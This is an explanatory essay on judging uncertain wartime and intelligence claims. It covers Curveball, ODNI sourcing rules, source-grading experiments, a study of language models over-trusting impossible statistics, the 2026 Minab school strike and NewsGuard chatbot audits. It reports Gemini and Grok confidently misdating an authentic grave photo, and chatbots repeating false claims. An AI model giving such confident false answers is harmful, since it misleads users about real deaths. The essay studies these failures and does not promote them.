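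Secretary of State Colin Powell used the claim at the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. According to the National Security Archive, both major official inquiries found that it relied mainly on Curveball. The division chief said he had warned Tenet by phone around midnight before the speech, and an officer recalled warning Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that Tenet and McLaughlin told the commission they didn't remember such warnings. Five senior BND officials later told Drogin and Goetz of the Los Angeles Times that Curveball had never claimed to make germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them. These officials had their own reputations to protect, and the commission found that the BND had officially continued to back him.

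After the invasion, American investigators found no evidence of mobile weapons plants. Two suspicious trailers that coalition forces had captured were almost certainly for producing hydrogen. In May 2004, the CIA formally judged Curveball's reporting to be fabricated.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) that July, after its staff had interviewed more than 200 people. The committee found that the estimate's main conclusions "either overstated or were not supported by the underlying intelligence reporting", as quoted in PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004). It also criticised the claim that Baghdad "has biological weapons" for going beyond what analysts knew without explaining the uncertainties, according to a summary in OnTheIssues' *the Senate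 Intelligence Committee unanimous report on Iraq* (2004). American agents, the committee found, had no direct access to Curveball or even to the people who questioned him, according to The Independent.

The WMD Commission agreed that the agencies had relied far too heavily on one man. It put more of the blame on DIA for not trying to check his claims, on analysts who resisted evidence against him, and on managers who didn't pass doubts about him on to Powell.

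The analysts had badly underestimated Iraq's biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War, so they had reason to fear doing it again. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced about 30,000 litres of biological agents. If the analysts had followed a rule of ignoring unconfirmed defectors, they might have repeated that mistake. The agencies could have kept Curveball's claim as a serious possibility and told their readers that it came almost entirely from one man they had been unable to check.

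### What American analysts must now disclose

A 2004 law required the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to make someone responsible for sound analytic methods. ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* dates the resulting standards to 2007. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities* reports that ODNI issued Directive 206 that October, requiring analysts to document the reports behind their judgments.

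A version dated 22 January 2015 replaced it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed that version in July 2026. According to ODNI's archived list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, the agencies' policies are under review. Federal News Network reported that a companion standard from December 2024 covers how to cite public and commercial data, including services that use AI.

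The 2015 text, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to explain their sources in words, in three ways, but doesn't require letter and number grades.

A source reference citation is a numbered endnote that identifies who produced a piece of information, when, and how to find it. Analysts write one for each source that a judgment depends on. They should cite the most original usable source, so an analyst writing about Tarn would cite the ministry's announcement rather than one of the forty news sites.

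A source descriptor is a short account of what makes a source more or less believable. It may cover the source's access, motives, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, and whether someone may be trying to deceive. If an analyst writes "according to" a source in the text, the descriptor should appear there as well as in an endnote. Directive 203, which sets general standards for analysis, also requires these descriptors.

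A source summary statement assesses all the sources together. It should cover their strengths and weaknesses, which ones matter most to the main judgments, and which ones really corroborate or contradict each other. A summary for Tarn might be: "This assessment relies mainly on Northland's defence ministry, which often exaggerates damage. News reports repeat its statement and add no evidence. A ship's captain separately reported a fire. Southland's law prevents residents from publishing what they saw." Powell would have learned from a similar statement in 2002 that nearly everything about the mobile plants came from Curveball. The directive requires the endnotes but only "strongly" encourages a source summary statement, so an analyst could comply by citing 100 separate reports without making clear that they all came from one man.

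Two other rules would be useful for chatbots. Analysts who cite something that may disappear, such as an internet post, must keep a record of it for at least a year. That would matter in Tarn, where a resident might delete a post out of fear. If analysts have to issue an urgent report without full sourcing, they must reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days.

A chatbot will rarely benefit from these disclosures, because under the directive agencies must remove sourcing information from anything they release to the public. A model that reads "Northland destroyed the depot" in a public assessment can't determine whether the agency relied on a satellite image, an intercepted call or the ministry's own announcement. The model shouldn't count the assessment as independent confirmation just because an intelligence agency published it.

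### Whether people keep the two scales apart

Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that military users mostly gave matching grades, such as A1, B2 and C3. Miron, Patten and Halpin reported in 1978 that graders may use the source's reliability as a clue to the report's credibility, but not the reverse. Matching grades can be correct, since reliable sources usually send true reports. But if officers almost never assign an A5 or an E2, they are probably missing some of the cases the system was meant to catch.

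Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, suggest another reason for matching grades. They call B2 an "accountability sweet spot" because it makes a report look valuable without making the officer look gullible. They also criticise vague terms such as "usually reliable", which one officer might use for a source that is right 60% of the time and another might reserve for one that is right 90% of the time. They think the grades hide subjective judgment instead of guiding it.

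In 1975 Samet tested how US Army captains interpreted the grades. The captains saw pairs of reports about two camps, such as one graded A3 and one graded C1, and chose the camp that the enemy was more likely to attack. In a separate task they gave a probability for each grade. A captain who chose the A3 camp should have given A3 a higher probability than C1. In a third of cases the two probabilities were equal or in the opposite order. The captains gave more weight to the number than to the letter.

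Kelly and colleagues tested 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Each participant saw six grades with no report attached. Everyone saw A1, A5, E1 and E5, and the other two grades included a C or a 3. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy such information would be, and how likely they would be to use it.

Both scales affected every rating, but how much each mattered depended on the wording of the question. When asked about accuracy, the analysts rated E1 slightly higher than A5, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. When asked how trustworthy the information was, they rated A5 higher, although the question was about the information and not the source. The public also found A5 more trustworthy but rated the two about equally accurate. If a 1 means that independent sources have confirmed a report,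 E1 should score far above A5 on accuracy, because the original source's unreliability no longer matters much. Participants may not have read a 1 that way, because their scale called it "completely credible".

It is less clear whether mismatched grades make people inconsistent. Mandel and colleagues found in 2023 that analysts who rated the same grade twice gave more similar answers when the letter and number matched. Kelly and colleagues suspected that the scoring formula caused this result, because it counted the same gap between two answers as a smaller error when the answers were close to 0 or 100. Under a different formula, the analysts were least consistent on the matching grades.

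These experiments show that the person who assigns a grade can't assume the reader will interpret it the same way. They didn't test whether anyone's judgments were correct, because the grades in the tests of interpretation didn't refer to real events.

### Whether probabilities would work better

One remedy would be to replace the grades with probabilities. "0.7" has a clearer meaning than "usually reliable", and investigators can later check an officer's calibration. A model can also use a probability directly in a calculation, but it would first have to convert "D3" into one. Likelihood ratios can show that Southland's admissions are strong evidence and its denials are weak evidence, which a single letter grade can't.

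But a probability alone doesn't show why a report is believable. Suppose two reports both have a credence of 0.6. In one, a good source describes an unlikely event, with a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood ratio of 13.5. In the other, a weak source describes an event with a prior of 0.5, and the ratio is 1.5. If both sources turn out to have copied a ministry that makes such claims whether or not they are true, both ratios fall to 1. The credence then drops to 0.1 for the first report but only to 0.5 for the second. An analyst who had recorded only "0.6" for each report couldn't work out these new values.

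"Cannot be judged" is also hard to express as a probability. An officer who knows nothing about a source might write 0.5, and a reader would mistake it for a finding. The numbers can be unstable too, since Samet's captains contradicted themselves when they gave probabilities. Officers working under censorship get little feedback to help them improve.

Irwin and Mandel propose replacing rigid all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines that depend on the context. For a model, the best approach is probably to combine probabilities with a written record. The model could note who made the claim, what they could have seen and what they stood to gain, then give a prior and a range for the likelihood ratio. Field officers may not have time for this, but a model can do it quickly. Writing the ratio as "6 to 30" instead of "30" shows the next reader that the estimate is uncertain.

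### Whether models separate source from content

In earlier experiments, models relied on a source's type or record even when it gave little information about the particular claim. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether models also check a report's content when they combine it with others. Models often spotted impossible statistics when they reviewed a claim alone, but still gave the claim nearly full weight when they combined it with other sources.

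The two Amazon researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and the open models Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think in over a million trials. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of customer retention, returns on advertising or the prevalence of a disease, and then gave its own estimate. One source, an analyst, sometimes gave only a number, sometimes described a sensible method with valid statistics, and sometimes described the same method with statistics that couldn't be right.

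In one chat, the analyst says that a study of 2,400 customers found a retention rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. The standard error for a sample of that size is about √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or 0.9 percentage points. The interval should therefore run from roughly 73.3% to 76.7%, which is nearly 60 times as wide as the analyst's. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would require millions of customers.

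When asked to review this claim alone, the six models identified the flaw in 95% to 100% of cases. Five of them caught an implausibly high correlation in the disease scenario 75% to 97% of the time, while GPT-5.4 caught it 20% of the time. In the advertising scenario, the flaw was a probability too small for the study's design to produce, and the best model caught it 23% of the time. The models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so the researchers counted only answers that named the specific flaw.

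To measure how far a model followed the analyst when it saw all four sources, Pradhan and Goley used an index:

index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

An index of 0 means the model's estimate matched the other sources, and 1 means it matched the analyst's. In one trial, the other sources put retention at about 82%, and the analyst put it at 49% with an impossibly narrow interval. Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious in its reasoning and then planned to estimate 52% to 55%. The midpoint of that range, 53.5%, gives an index of (53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82), or about 0.86.

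When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a description of a sensible method moved the models towards the analyst's estimate, and valid statistics moved them further. Impossible statistics had about 74% of the extra effect that valid ones had. In the retention scenario, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the impossible interval in only 12% to 29% of trials, and even then they endorsed the analyst about half to three-quarters of the time.

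The models gave little weight to an analyst who sounded technical but used a method that didn't suit the question, so they did take that part of the content into account. Pradhan and Goley then examined the internal activity of the two open models. A simple classifier could use it to tell whether the method was suitable, even in a scenario it hadn't been trained on. The classifier could also tell valid from impossible statistics when a model was given the claim alone, but it did little better than chance when the model was given all four sources.

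The researchers then tried telling the models to think critically, which did almost nothing. They also tried a checklist that named the exact statistical errors to look for, but in practice nobody could write one without knowing the errors in advance. The table shows the index for an analyst who disagreed with everyone else, calculated from the changes that Pradhan and Goley report.

| Model | Impossible statistics, no checklist | Valid statistics, no checklist | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, checklist |
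|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the checklist made models distrustful in general instead of helping them tell good statistics from bad, but this seems too strong. The gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, and GPT-5.4 lost far more trust in the impossible ones. Qwen and OLMo came to trust both kinds more. The conclusion fits Opus and Sonnet best, since both also became much less willing to follow an analyst with valid statistics.

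The scenarios came from business and health, none of the sources was a government at war, and war reports seldom include confidence intervals, so the results may not carry over to war. The models are also older than some that did well when other researchers told them how far reports depended on each other. Still, a ministry could exploit the same weakness. If Northland announced that exactly 97.62% of its missiles had hit their targets, based on analysis of 12 drone flights, a model might give this more weight than "most of our missiles hit". The analyst's presentation also affected the models most when nobody agreed with the analyst, and under censorship a ministry's account may be the only detailed one.

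It might help to have the model check each report alone and record any specific flaw before combining them, though Pradhan and Goley did not test this. Code could handle the arithmetic. Developers would need to test this method on sound reports too, since the models criticised every valid claim they reviewed. They could also follow the Admiralty rule more literally by hiding the source's name while the model judges the content. The model would still need to know where a witness was standing, because a report of a fireball behind the port is much weaker evidence if the witness couldn't see the port.

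## How a wartime claim is verified, and the case of the Minab school strike

News agencies, UN inquiries and groups that count civilian deaths also have to decide what to do with claims they can't confirm. They require different amounts of evidence because they use the results differently.

### Four sets of rules

A news agency has to publish within minutes, and it can correct itself within the hour. If Northland's ministry announces on the record that it hit the depot at Tarn, an agency can report this without a second source, because the news is that the ministry said so, but the reporter must attribute the claim to the ministry. Agencies are stricter about anonymous sources. The Associated Press requires an anonymous source to have direct knowledge and normally wants a second one, with a rare exception for someone in authority who gives very detailed information. Reuters requires an editor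 to approve a story that relies on one anonymous source. The BBC tells its journalists to be reluctant to rely on any single source, and to prefer a named one if they must. A story that accurately reports who made a claim can satisfy all these rules even if the claim is false.

A UN inquiry has months to work and may accuse a government of breaking the law, so it has to reach its own conclusion. Such inquiries usually ask whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that something happened, meaning that the evidence would persuade an ordinarily careful person. Criminal courts require stronger proof because they can send people to prison, while an inquiry can only publish its findings and pass on evidence. The Human Rights Council asked its mission on Iran to establish the facts of alleged violations and preserve the evidence, according to a report by the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran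 (2026).

The London-based group Airwars records civilian harm in wars and tries not to miss any deaths, so it publishes claims that would not satisfy a UN inquiry and grades each one. A claim from a single source is "weak". A "fair" claim has at least two credible sources and evidence that a warring party attacked nearby, and a "confirmed" claim is one the responsible party has admitted. The group also has grades for claims that blame different parties and for claims that later evidence undermines. A well-documented strike can stay at "fair" for years because the attacker won't admit it. A model that read "fair" as "doubtful" would be treating the attacker's silence as evidence that nothing happened.

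The Berkeley Protocol, which the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2020, tells investigators how to find, save and check online material so that a court can use it years later. It sets no standard for how much evidence is enough to believe a claim. An investigator who found a resident's video of the burning depot would record its web address and the time, save the whole page, and compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The investigator would then check who posted the video, what technical data the file contains, and whether the scene matches the claimed place and date.

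On the first afternoon, an agency could report Northland's announcement and an investigator could save the video, but a UN inquiry could not yet reach a conclusion. A model that tells a user the UN "has not confirmed" the strike should add that the UN has had little time to investigate.

### Three claims about one school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, explosions destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. The school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The news contained three claims, and good evidence for each arrived at a different time: that munitions had hit the school, that they had killed a certain number of people, and that a particular country had fired them.

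The figures in the table are the author's estimates of the answers a well-calibrated model should have given after four days, based on what was public by then. Each death-toll range is meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true number.

| Date in 2026 | Credence that munitions hit the school | Number of deaths | Credence that US forces fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 0.95 | 60 to 220 | 0.6 |
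| 12 March | above 0.99 | 130 to 185 | 0.98 |
| 10 April | above 0.99 | 148 to 170 | 0.98 |
| 8 October | above 0.99 | 156 to 168 | 0.99 |

### 28 February: a video and a rising toll

Iranian officials and state media supplied the first death tolls. Within hours, the state broadcaster reported 40 deaths, and the Tasnim news agency quoted Minab's governor as saying that 51 students had died, according to Airwars's incident record (2026). A Red Crescent spokesperson put the toll at at least 108 the same day, and by Sunday it had reached 153, according to New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026).

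The reported toll quadrupled in a day, but this was little evidence of whether it was invented, because an honest count also rises while rescuers are still digging. A Minab resident later said in Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) that doctors at the local hospital had also estimated at least 108 bodies that evening and thought this was probably an undercount. The hospital and the Red Crescent may well have been using the same count, so a model shouldn't treat the matching figures as independent.

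Iran shut down the internet that day and kept most foreign journalists out of the country. Some videos still reached Telegram, including one of a crowd outside a partly collapsed, smoking building. A journalist writing for New Lines Magazine first used still frames from the video to search for earlier copies and found none from before 28 February. A source had said the school was on Resalat Boulevard, next to the naval base. The journalist spent about half an hour comparing satellite pictures of the street with the trees and the outline of the building in the video. Someone on Telegram had matched the same features, which helped the journalist confirm the exact spot.

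According to the article, three people located the school independently. The journalist's own match was only partly independent, because the Telegram post appeared before it was complete. This matters less for a location than for an eyewitness account, because anyone can compare the trees and the kerb again.

The video is the main reason for a credence of 0.95 on the first evening. Anyone abroad with a web browser could check it without trusting Iran's government. Residents, rescuers and doctors knew far more, but most of them couldn't tell anyone outside the country. A US official told the Associated Press that the US military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school, but in public the military said only that it was "looking into" the reports.

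The number of deaths was much less certain. Every figure came from the Iranian side, and rescuers had not finished. The school had 264 students, according to an education ministry spokesperson quoted by Airwars, so the toll could have been far above 108. A model could have told the user that Iranian officials reported more than 100 deaths and that nobody outside Iran had been able to count them.

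It was also unclear who had fired. The United States and Israel were both bombing Iran, and either might have attacked a naval base. The estimated probabilities are 0.6 that the United States fired, 0.3 that Israel did, and 0.1 that an Iranian missile went wrong. A model with only the first day's evidence should not have stated as fact that the United States was responsible, even though that turned out to be true.

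### False pictures and real graves

Social media accounts that support restoring Iran's monarchy soon claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had hit the school with a failed missile. Their photograph showed snow-capped mountains and came from Zanjan, roughly 800 miles away. The next day, similar accounts circulated a screenshot in which the Guard appeared to confess, but the screenshot came from a Telegram channel that supports the monarchy.

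Exposing these fakes removed the evidence for a misfire but did not show who fired. A model that gave a misfire a credence of 0.1 before it saw the photograph should have returned to about 0.1 after learning it was fake, or perhaps slightly lower, since people with good evidence have less need for fakes. The New Lines article says that the question remains open without weapon fragments or pictures of the impact, although someone who read only the headline might think the article had settled it.

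Three days after the strike, state television showed thousands of people at a funeral in Minab. Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, and some opposition accounts abroad immediately called it AI-generated. Later checks confirmed the photograph was authentic (the episode is described in Alimardani and Rigot, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, 2026). Iran's government has long dismissed evidence of its own abuses as foreign fabrication, and here some of its opponents did the same with real evidence.

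A different burial picture, showing people leaning over body bags, was AI-generated. The British MP Zarah Sultana was among those who shared it. Siwei Lyu, a specialist in media forensics, told the fact-checking group Full Fact that several shrouds had identical faces on them and that some people in the background had impossible limbs. The account that posted the earliest copy Full Fact found said it had shared the picture "symbolically".

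Full Fact called the image fake but noted that satellite analysis showed several strikes and burn marks around a school in Minab. The fact that the image was fake was not evidence that the children were alive.

Iran's government also used the real deaths for propaganda. The Minab resident told the Associated Press that parents had to take part in the funeral. Amnesty International, which investigated the strike in March, accused the authorities of exploiting the families' suffering. Amnesty International USA later criticised the Pentagon too, saying that the US military should have collected and verified information that would have led it not to attack the school. A government's use of an event for propaganda is weak evidence that it invented the event, because governments also exploit real deaths.

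### What Gemini and Grok said about the graves

Users who asked chatbots about the foreign minister's photograph got confident but contradictory answers. Google's Gemini placed it in Turkey in 2023, and xAI's Grok placed it in Jakarta in 2021. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* lists both as false claims about an authentic picture.

Both answers sound plausible because Turkey buried tens of thousands of people after the earthquake of February 2023, and Jakarta dug long rows of graves for Covid victims in 2021. A model that matches a picture to the most familiar similar event could easily give either answer, though nobody has shown that this caused the errors. The Guardian describes the Minab photograph as showing rows of 20 graves, with more than 60 already dug and dozens more marked out in chalk.

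The database entry relies only on The Guardian's article, so the account of the chatbots' errors is a single-source claim. It is still fairly safe to believe, because other people could have shown the same chatbots the same photograph and contradicted the newspaper if it was wrong.

Researchers confirmed the location by comparing the photograph with satellite imagery and other pictures of the site. State media had also released drone footage of workers digging a grid of small graves. That footage alone would not have convinced someone who suspected Iran's government of staging the scene, but the satellite imagery did not come from Iran.

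If Gemini and Grok had been able to search for images, they could have made a simpler check by looking for older copies of the photograph. Photographs of a famous disaster usually have older copies online. If a search would find an older copy of such a photograph nine times in ten, finding none would reduce the odds that this one was old by a factor of ten. Finding no older copy is good evidence here because Iran's censors have no power over Turkish and Indonesian websites.

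A chatbot without such a tool could have said it didn't know where the picture was taken. Gemini and Grok each named another country and year, which gave users a reason to think Iran had faked the burials, and perhaps the deaths. Their answers conflicted, so a user who asked both would have learned that at least one was wrong.

A user later got a correct answer, but that doesn't show that a company had fixed the problem. By then the model may have been able to find articles about the verification, and chatbots' answers also vary from one attempt to the next.

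### 12 March: American officials point to the United States

The evidence about who fired became much stronger in the second week of the war. Reuters (2026) reported on 5 March that US military investigators thought US forces were likely responsible. A person briefed on the preliminary intelligence told CBS News that the United States had probably hit the school in error, and two sources told it that Israel was not operating in the area. Daily Herald cited a US official and a second person briefed on the findings, who blamed outdated intelligence. An unnamed official said in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026) that the military had opened a formal investigation by 12 March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault.

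The sources for these four reports were probably all describing the same preliminary assessment rather than confirming its conclusion independently. The reports make it very likely that the assessment existed, but they are much weaker evidence that it was correct.

A single assessment of this kind is still strong evidence, because it went against the interest of the military that made it. Suppose the probability that officials would have leaked such a finding by 12 March was 0.3 if US forces had fired and 0.015 if they had not. The likelihood ratio is then 20, which raises the odds that US forces fired from 1.5 to 30, and the credence from 0.6 to about 0.97.

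Physical evidence supported the same conclusion. The New York Times (2026) used satellite imagery to show that the school building had once belonged to the base and that a fence had separated them between 2013 and 2016, which fits the account of outdated intelligence. It also verified video of a Tomahawk, a long-range American cruise missile that neither Iran nor Israel is known to have. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the building was on a US target list. A credence of 0.98 allows for the officials and the analysts having made the same mistake.

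President Donald Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain, and then said he would accept the Pentagon's result. He also suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks. His denial deserved little weight because he offered no evidence when he blamed Iran and had a reason to deny responsibility no matter who had fired.

By this time there was little doubt that munitions had hit the school, although accounts still conflicted on the details. The provincial governor put the strike at about 10:45, while an injured teacher remembered the first explosion at around 11:16. A satellite image from about 10:30 showed no damage, which is consistent with either time. Witnesses mentioned two missiles and an official mentioned three. Survivors of an explosion often disagree about such details, and a model should not require accounts to agree on the exact minute before accepting that the strike happened.

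The death toll remained the weakest claim. News reports gave figures of 165, 168 and 175, but all depended on Iranian authorities, who had not published a list of names, and families feared punishment for speaking to foreign media. The range of 130 to 185 therefore extends well below the official figures and slightly above them.

Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that the military completed the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week of the strike, and that these indicated American responsibility. The public learned this only in July.

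### 10 April: Iran lowers its own figure

On 9 April Ebrahim Taheri, the prosecutor of Minab County, announced a final toll of 156 instead of 168. He listed 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Investigators had identified 155 of them, many through DNA.

The lower number is easier to believe than the higher one because it was inconvenient for Iran. By June the country's footballers were wearing pins marked "#168" at the World Cup, and its negotiating team called itself "Minab 168". Officials who wanted to exaggerate the deaths had no obvious reason to cut the total by 12. The earlier count could also have been an honest mistake. A parliamentary spokesperson said about 40% of the bodies could not be identified at first, and the explosions left many remains in pieces, so workers may have counted some people twice.

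The prosecutor's list also corrected the impression that most of the dead students were girls. According to the prosecutor, they were 73 boys and 47 girls. Iranian officials in Geneva had said in March that the dead were 168 children, mostly girls, and many reports had called Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school, though it taught boys and girls on separate floors.

Older figures continued to circulate. On 19 May Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave a toll of about 180. In July Cohen cited Iranian state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in total. People seem to have taken 168, the total number of deaths, as the number of children killed and then added adults to it. A model that averaged all the published tolls, or took the most common one, would have been less accurate than one that looked for the latest count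 and checked how officials had compiled it.

Iranian forensic staff were best placed to check the total because they had the bodies and the DNA results, but outsiders could check the names. Making up a victim is harder than making up a total, because people can look for a named child's parents, classmates and grave. Airwars includes a government official's figures in its minimum toll only if independent sources support them, and it found such sources for 152 of the 156 people on the list.

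The range of 148 to 170 allows for a few mistaken names and for some deaths that the prosecutor had missed.

### 8 October: 157 names and an unpublished report

Airwars' 8 October update gave a minimum of 157 dead, all named, and a maximum of 168. It counted 123 children, none older than 13. The group had gone through dozens of sources and rebuilt family trees to link siblings to each other and to parents who had also died.

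Airwars's minimum is one higher than the prosecutor's "final" toll, so his list probably left someone out or the two sources counted differently, for example on whether to include the fetus. Further down, the same page still gives an earlier minimum of 152. A retrieval tool that passes only one paragraph to a model could therefore deliver a figure that Airwars has replaced.

Many of the testimonies that Airwars used appeared in Iranian media, which work under government control, so the sources for different names are not fully independent of the state, even when each article is based on an interview with a different family. Some support comes from groups with no loyalty to the government. The Balochistan Human Rights Documentation Network, which documents abuses against an ethnic minority in the region, spoke with two bereaved families, and a representative of Iranian teachers' unions was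 in contact with people in Minab. These contacts don't verify all 157 names, but they make it very unlikely that the list is largely invented.

On 17 March the UN mission told reporters that its investigation was at an early stage. In September it reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) and Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission noted that credible civil society groups also held the United States responsible. Some of its evidence may overlap with theirs, so its finding is not fully independent confirmation.

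The mission's account of intent is easy to misreport. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) states that the missile "was aimed at a primary school". The mission concluded that the United States deliberately targeted the building, but it did not conclude that American officers knew children were inside. It blamed them for failing to verify what the building was, and judged this reckless and "beyond mere negligence". The preliminary American assessment also held that US forces hit the building because of old intelligence. The two accounts differ mainly on how blameworthy the mistake was, and a model can't settle that question with more satellite images.

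The United States had still not published its own findings. An officer from outside Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, submitted an initial report in April. On 19 May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end". Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month Trump called an American mistake "possible" but doubted that there could be a conclusive report, and suggested, without giving evidence, that imagery of American missile fragments might be AI-generated.

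*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's interviews with officials, who said that by September the report had been nearly complete for months. A Pentagon spokesperson said only that the incident remained under investigation. Erfan's headline goes further than the facts support, because officials involved in an unreleased review had listed reliance on an AI targeting system as one of several causes, and the Pentagon had announced no conclusion. No official report appears to have been public by early December.

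The closest thing to an official admission was a statement that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the neighbouring base. The United States had still not admitted to the attack, but a model should not for that reason answer "no" when asked whether the United States carried it out.

The delay is some evidence of American responsibility. In 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility less than a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul. A report clearing US forces would also have helped the administration, because the president kept denying responsibility. Suppose a report clearing US forces had a 0.9 probability of becoming public by October, and a report blaming them had a 0.3 probability. The continued secrecy then favours American responsibility by a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.1, or 7. The ratio would be lower if Central Command needed to protect secret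 targeting methods, although about two dozen Democratic senators argued that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account.

The same UN report also blamed the United States for a missile that killed 22 people at and around a sports hall in Lamerd, which the United States denies firing. A model shouldn't simply apply its 0.99 from Minab to Lamerd. Verified video of a Tomahawk and the American military's own preliminary assessment supported the UN's conclusion about Minab, and the model would need to look for comparable evidence about Lamerd.

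## How chatbots have done on breaking and contested news

Gemini and Grok each gave a wrong place and year for the photograph of the Minab graves, but two answers about one picture don't show how often chatbots make such mistakes. Journalists, fact-checkers and academics have tried to measure this with larger sets of questions. They mostly ask about claims they already know to be false, so there is much more evidence about how often chatbots accept false claims than about how often they reject true ones.

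### More answers and fewer refusals

NewsGuard, the company that tested chatbots on the Chinese cargo planes, has audited major chatbots since July 2024. For each audit, its analysts pick ten false claims from the news and write three prompts about each. A neutral prompt asks about the claim, a leading prompt assumes it is true and asks for details, and a malicious prompt asks for help spreading it.

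Ten chatbots repeated false claims in response to 18% of test prompts in August 2024 and 35% a year later, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard blames web search, saying that chatbots that could search stopped citing their cutoff dates and began to rely on sites that propagandists had filled with falsehoods.

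Whether the chatbots got worse depends on how one counts refusals. NewsGuard (2025) also gives a failure rate that includes refusals as well as false answers. That rate fell from 49% to 35%, as the chatbots corrected 65% of the falsehoods instead of 51%. But among the prompts they answered, the share of false answers rose from about 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. For a user who can look elsewhere, a confident falsehood may do much more harm than a refusal, so the 2024 chatbots may have been safer for someone asking whether to flee a city.

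The rate has not risen steadily. It was already 26.67% in NewsGuard's *November 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024), and just over 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Each audit uses new claims, so some of the change probably reflects which falsehoods were spreading at the time. Rates also differ widely between chatbots. The Decoder reported that in August 2025 Claude repeated 10% of the false claims, Gemini about 17% and Perplexity about 47%, although Perplexity had corrected every false claim it was tested on a year earlier. But each chatbot received only 30 prompts, so the gap between Claude and Gemini was only two answers.

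A third of the prompts imitate people who want to spread lies, so the 35% figure doesn't measure how often curious users get false answers. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says the audits include these prompts because propagandists use chatbots this way. It also explains that analysts test each claim in the month it is spreading, before many corrections exist. That makes the audits a better guide to wartime news than tests of old rumours would be.

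NewsGuard gains commercially if its audits make other chatbots look unreliable, and it chooses the claims the audits test. It sells ratings of news sites, and AI companies use its data to train and restrict their models. It has also launched its own chatbot and promises that Russian and Chinese propagandists won't be able to get their hoaxes into the chatbot's answers.

Researchers with no stake in NewsGuard have also found frequent errors. BBC/EBU research by public broadcasters in 18 countries found a significant problem in 45% of the answers that four assistants gave about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, so they have an interest too, but it would be surprising if all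 these errors were invented. The finding that errors are common is more reliable than the exact percentages.

NewsGuard says its own chatbot answers only from about 12,000 sites that the company rates as reliable. That should keep out fake newspapers that Northland sets up, but it would also keep out a Tarn resident's post about a fire and any local outlet too new or too small to have a rating. NewsGuard's standard audit tests chatbots on false claims, so it would reward the chatbot for excluding the fake newspapers but could not detect that local reports were missing.

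### State propaganda in July 2026

In mid-July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false narratives that China, Iran, Russia or their supporters had spread since December. They asked one neutral and one leading question about each narrative, and did not use malicious prompts. NPR counted an answer as a success only if it rejected the falsehood at the start, analysed the premise or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots succeeded about three-quarters of the time.

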